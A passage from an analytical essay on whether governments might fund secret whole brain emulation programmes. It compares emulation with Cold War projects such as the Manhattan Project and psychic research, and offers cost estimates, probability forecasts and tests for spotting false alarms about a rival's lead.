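The human emulation looks cheaper than the human wiring diagram it would need, probably because the $100 billion estimate for the diagram is based on current equipment prices, while the emulation estimate is for two decades from now. Schons calls his budgets and dates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The human emulation could also take 20 to 50 years longer. Using a 2014 model, Sandberg estimated an even chance of success by 2064, if emulation is possible at all.

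*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* agrees that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would cost about $100 billion today, but suggests that expansion microscopy might reduce this to $4 billion. The lower figure assumes a combination of tissue preparation and fast optics that nobody has built yet. Completing the scan in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and, at peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers, a workforce comparable to that of a single large factory.

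At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of GDP that would be about $120 billion a year in today's American economy. Spread over five years, a $100 billion brain scan would cost a sixth of that each year, and a $4 billion scan would cost 1/150. If the lower estimate is right, a state could one day scan a human brain in secret without anything like a crash programme.

### Where emulation resembles the earlier cases

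Nobody has emulated a whole brain, even a worm's. The worm's wiring diagram dates from 1986, so sceptics can fairly ask why its brain still hasn't been emulated forty years later. Schons replies that the worm is a poor test because it twists and swings its head too fast for current methods to follow all its neurons. That explains the delay, but it also means that a complete wiring diagram is not enough to emulate even a very small brain.

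The possible reward from brain emulation is as large as any expected from the Cold War programmes. An official who believes that emulation could produce workers and soldiers who can be copied will need little evidence to ask for a study.

Progress is also easy to exaggerate. A report that China has simulated a brain with 86 billion neurons would be literally true, but a hurried reader would probably take it to mean a human brain. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about an American project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The article notes doubts about whether the model is feasible or useful, but "digital twin" sounds a lot like an emulation.

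Captain LaMothe's 1972 report on Soviet parapsychology relied on a popular book and a company's sales proposal. A modern analyst could use press releases to write an equally alarming report on brain emulation, and most of its individual facts would be correct.

### Where it differs

Few scientists doubt that nerve cells produce thought, and emulation can produce results that convince a sceptic. Both make a very large programme more likely than it ever was for telepathy. A model of a fly's brain makes predictions that a laboratory can test, for example by silencing one group of neurons. Officials will have much better evidence than a remote viewer's sketch of a crane if such predictions keep succeeding in larger animals.

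But accepted physics doesn't guarantee success. The memo on the AI transition argues that the hardest problem is learning. Synapses change over hours and days through complex chemistry, and the methods that can show a synapse in detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapse change in that detail inside a living brain. The memo estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but it doesn't establish how many would be enough. Emulation's prospects are therefore much better than telepathy's, but worse than the atomic bomb's after physicists had split the atom.

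The high cost of scanning and computing makes a complete secret attempt less likely and limits what a small programme could do. Stargate cost under $1 million a year, which would have been enough to use remote viewing if it had worked. At that rate, a $4 billion scan would take more than 4,000 years to fund. An emulation programme with such a small budget couldn't copy a person, so its sponsor would need another aim, such as assessing a rival's work or improving a model of a small brain circuit.

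But such a study would be easy to start. Schons says a gaming computer can run a simple model of a fly's brain, and the map is free. Soon after the male fly map came out, hobbyists were using it to steer flies through *Minecraft* and *Doom*. An intelligence agency could do the same with two or three people and no new equipment.

Open science probably lowers the chance of a secret programme overall. The CIA relied on rumours and émigrés to judge Soviet telepathy research, but it can read published papers on the fly brain and download the data. A state that can see its rival's progress has less reason to fear a hidden lead. But openness is only a partial protection, because it also lets a state copy everything its rivals publish and keep its own last steps secret.

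Emulation research also lacks the embarrassment that led the CIA to want a discreet laboratory for its psychic research. Brain mapping is respectable, and American intelligence already funds it openly. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* says that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, helped pay for mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The work took more than 150 scientists over seven years. FlyWire, which produced the earlier fly map, also lists IARPA among its funders.

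Nothing in these accounts suggests that IARPA's programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, aimed to copy people. But in Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*, the programme's former manager calls it a "moonshot investment" that prepares for work on the whole brain. A foreign intelligence officer could interpret that as a hint of a secret second stage, much as the CIA interpreted published Soviet psychic research in 1977.

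The small number of experts would make a large programme hard to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. If a government recruited 50 of them, more than a tenth of the field, and they stopped publishing, the rest would probably notice.

On balance, these differences matter less for small secret studies than for large programmes. Free data and cheap computing make a small study easier to start, but the field's openness and respectability make secrecy less necessary. The better science makes a crash programme considerably more likely, but only once there are results to show. Until then, its cost is a strong reason to wait.

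### Would governments notice, and could they keep the secret?

In 2011, after a public debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, readers argued online about how governments would respond to brain emulation. According to one reader, Hanson thought governments were too stupid to notice early emulation or AI and understand its implications. Hanson had reportedly also called the Manhattan Project a wartime anomaly and pointed out that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long.

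The same reader was not convinced, and argued that secrecy would be worth far more for emulation than for encryption. A four-year lead, like America's over the Soviet Union in testing an atomic bomb, could be decisive. Another reader thought that specialists inside government would understand the technology perfectly well, but doubted whether their superiors would listen and approve the money.

The Cold War cases support the second reader. Intelligence officers took an interest in telepathy, which had far weaker evidence behind it, and IARPA has funded brain mapping, so at least one agency is already paying attention to it. The doubt about approval matters mainly for very large programmes.

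The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can keep a large programme secret without a world war. But a programme hidden from the public may not be hidden from a rival. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project while Congress did not know what it was for. Software is easier to steal than a bomb factory, so an emulation programme could stay hidden from the public for years and still lose its lead.

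*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state could probably not hide a programme to build superintelligent AI, because the programme would have to be so large, and that a rival who discovered it might attack before it finished. This argument applies only partly to emulation. The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme with 40 to 50 facilities, and a human brain scan might need only one large factory. Buying 16,000 specialised microscopes without raising suspicion would be harder than hiding the factory.

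Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness depends on secure computers. If computers are always easy to break into, openness could be more dangerous, since thieves could run the published software on stolen machines. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards thinking that good security is possible, and tentatively recommend open research. The Cold War record also favours openness, because several secret programmes started or grew when officials could not check a rumour. Open research would not stop a determined government, but it would give alarmists less to speculate about.

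Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers were still slow enough to make its effects gradual. That argument has weakened since 2014. Computing power has grown, and Zanichelli and colleagues now consider a lack of biological data a more basic limit. Even so, the AI transition memo estimates that each of the first human copies would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips to run at normal speed.

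Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) focuses more on whether emulation research is wise. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, one consideration is that emulations of simple animals would come first and give society some warning. Another is that brain research might lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without copying it and which Bostrom considers less safe than other AI. Both affect the incentives for secrecy. Early warning gives governments time to react calmly, but also a cue to start racing. Useful by-products such as neuromorphic AI give an agency a reason to fund research that will never produce a human emulation.

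80,000 Hours also quotes a 2013 paper by Eth and colleagues, who thought people would most likely use emulation for "moderately cooperative ends". They named the choice between cooperation and competition as one of the two largest uncertainties.

### Whether a secret programme already exists

No covert emulation programme is publicly known, but this is very weak evidence against a small one. The British remote-viewing study stayed secret for about six years, and it ended only because the results were poor. Suppose an observer gives a 30 per cent chance that some state has a small classified programme, and a 10 per cent chance that the public would have heard of it by now if it existed. The lack of news should lower the first estimate to about 28 per cent.

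A lack of news is stronger evidence against a crash programme. If the initial chance that one exists is 2 per cent, and outsiders would notice it four times in five, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 0.4 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the contrast doesn't depend on them. One participant in the 2011 exchange argued that most people don't know about the National Security Agency's secret technology because the agency hides it so well. This may be true, but people would also hear nothing about a project that didn't exist.

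### Small classified studies

If a major power's intelligence officials come to believe that a rival leads in emulation, there is about a 75 per cent chance that one of their country's agencies will fund classified work on the subject within ten years, counting short studies. This estimate is in the upper half of the 40 to 90 per cent range suggested by the earlier cases because a first study would cost little. It is not higher because an agency might learn enough from published work or, like IARPA, fund open research.

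A classified programme that runs for several years and does its own experiments is less likely, at perhaps 35 per cent. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a short summary of the field, lists what different budgets could buy. About $100,000 would pay for a roadmap or a small technical pilot, and $1 million for a detailed roadmap or a prototype instrument. An official can approve projects of these sizes without much argument, but a biology laboratory needs staff, equipment and a sponsor who will defend it every year.

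Declassified files could show that this prediction is wrong. Historians might find two separate cases in which officials judged that a rival led in emulation, but no agency paid for classified work in the next ten years. If such judgements lead to classified funding 75 per cent of the time, both cases would turn out this way only about one time in sixteen. Governments usually take decades to open such files, so the evidence will come slowly, and most of it will be American.

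### A crash programme

There is probably a less than 1 per cent chance that fear of a rival will lead a state to start a crash programme before anyone has emulated a mammal. A finance ministry would have to believe that such a programme had a good chance of success, and no current result could persuade it. The prediction would be clearly wrong if a state spent more than 0.1 per cent of its GDP a year on emulation (about $30 billion in the United States) before a mouse emulation worked.

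A convincing mouse emulation would make a crash programme more likely. The emulation would have to learn and to predict how a real mouse behaves in situations its builders had not used to adjust the model. If officials also had good evidence that a rival was working on a human emulation, the chance of a crash programme might rise to between 10 and 20 per cent. That estimate is very rough because the closest precedents are a few famous weapons.

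A secret programme costing a few billion dollars a year would be more likely in those circumstances, with a probability of perhaps 30 per cent. It could pay for a human scan if costs fall as Schons expects, and a government could fund it without reorganising its economy. This estimate would look too high if three or four major powers had strong evidence of a rival's human programme and none of them spent even $1 billion a year in response.

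Open cooperation is also possible. The summary of the field describes how governments, charities and companies could build a human emulation together, as they did with the Human Genome Project. The American NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a public programme that aims to map the whole mouse brain, and the human brain in less detail. If governments keep funding such work openly, a later secret programme will have less to discover for itself, but getting far ahead will also be harder.

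Competition from AI makes all the large programmes less likely. The AI transition memo puts spending on AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and spending on emulation in the low tens of millions. A government that fears falling behind in machine intelligence will probably fund AI first. AI may also make emulation cheaper by tracing neurons automatically, so this competition could delay the large programmes without ending interest in them.

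### False alarms about a rival

There is about a 70 per cent chance that, before the first mouse emulation works, officials in at least one major power will warn that a rival has taken a dangerous lead. Most such early warnings will probably exaggerate. The technology sounds alarming, its milestones are ambiguous, and companies and laboratories have reasons to make their results sound important.

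The first half of this prediction would be wrong if someone built a mouse emulation and neither public statements nor later declassified files contained such a warning. The second half would be wrong if archives, inspections or defectors showed that most of the accused programmes had been as advanced as officials said. That could happen, since Western governments badly underestimated Soviet biological weapons.

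Claims about emulation are easier to check than claims about telepathy, because outsiders can test some of them with arithmetic, as RAND did when it worked out how many people the supposed Soviet psychic budget would employ. Suppose a source reports that a rival has secretly scanned a human brain. The AI transition memo estimates that this would take about 190,000 microscope-years with current electron microscopes, so a laboratory with 20 of them would need 9,500 years. Even with the faster expansion method, which nobody has yet demonstrated, 500 microscopes would need 32 years. The images would also fill at least 2 zettabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, about two thousand times as much as images of a mouse brain.

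An analyst who hears such a report should therefore ask where the microscopes are, who made them and where the data is stored. These questions could miss a programme that used a secret new scanning method, although according to the memo even a superintelligent AI probably could not find a fundamentally better method.

The test is much less informative about modelling. A team that worked out how synapses change during learning might need only published maps, a modest laboratory and rented computers, none of which would stand out in a satellite photograph. If a rival gains a real lead in secret, it will probably be in modelling, where a false alarm would also be hardest to disprove.
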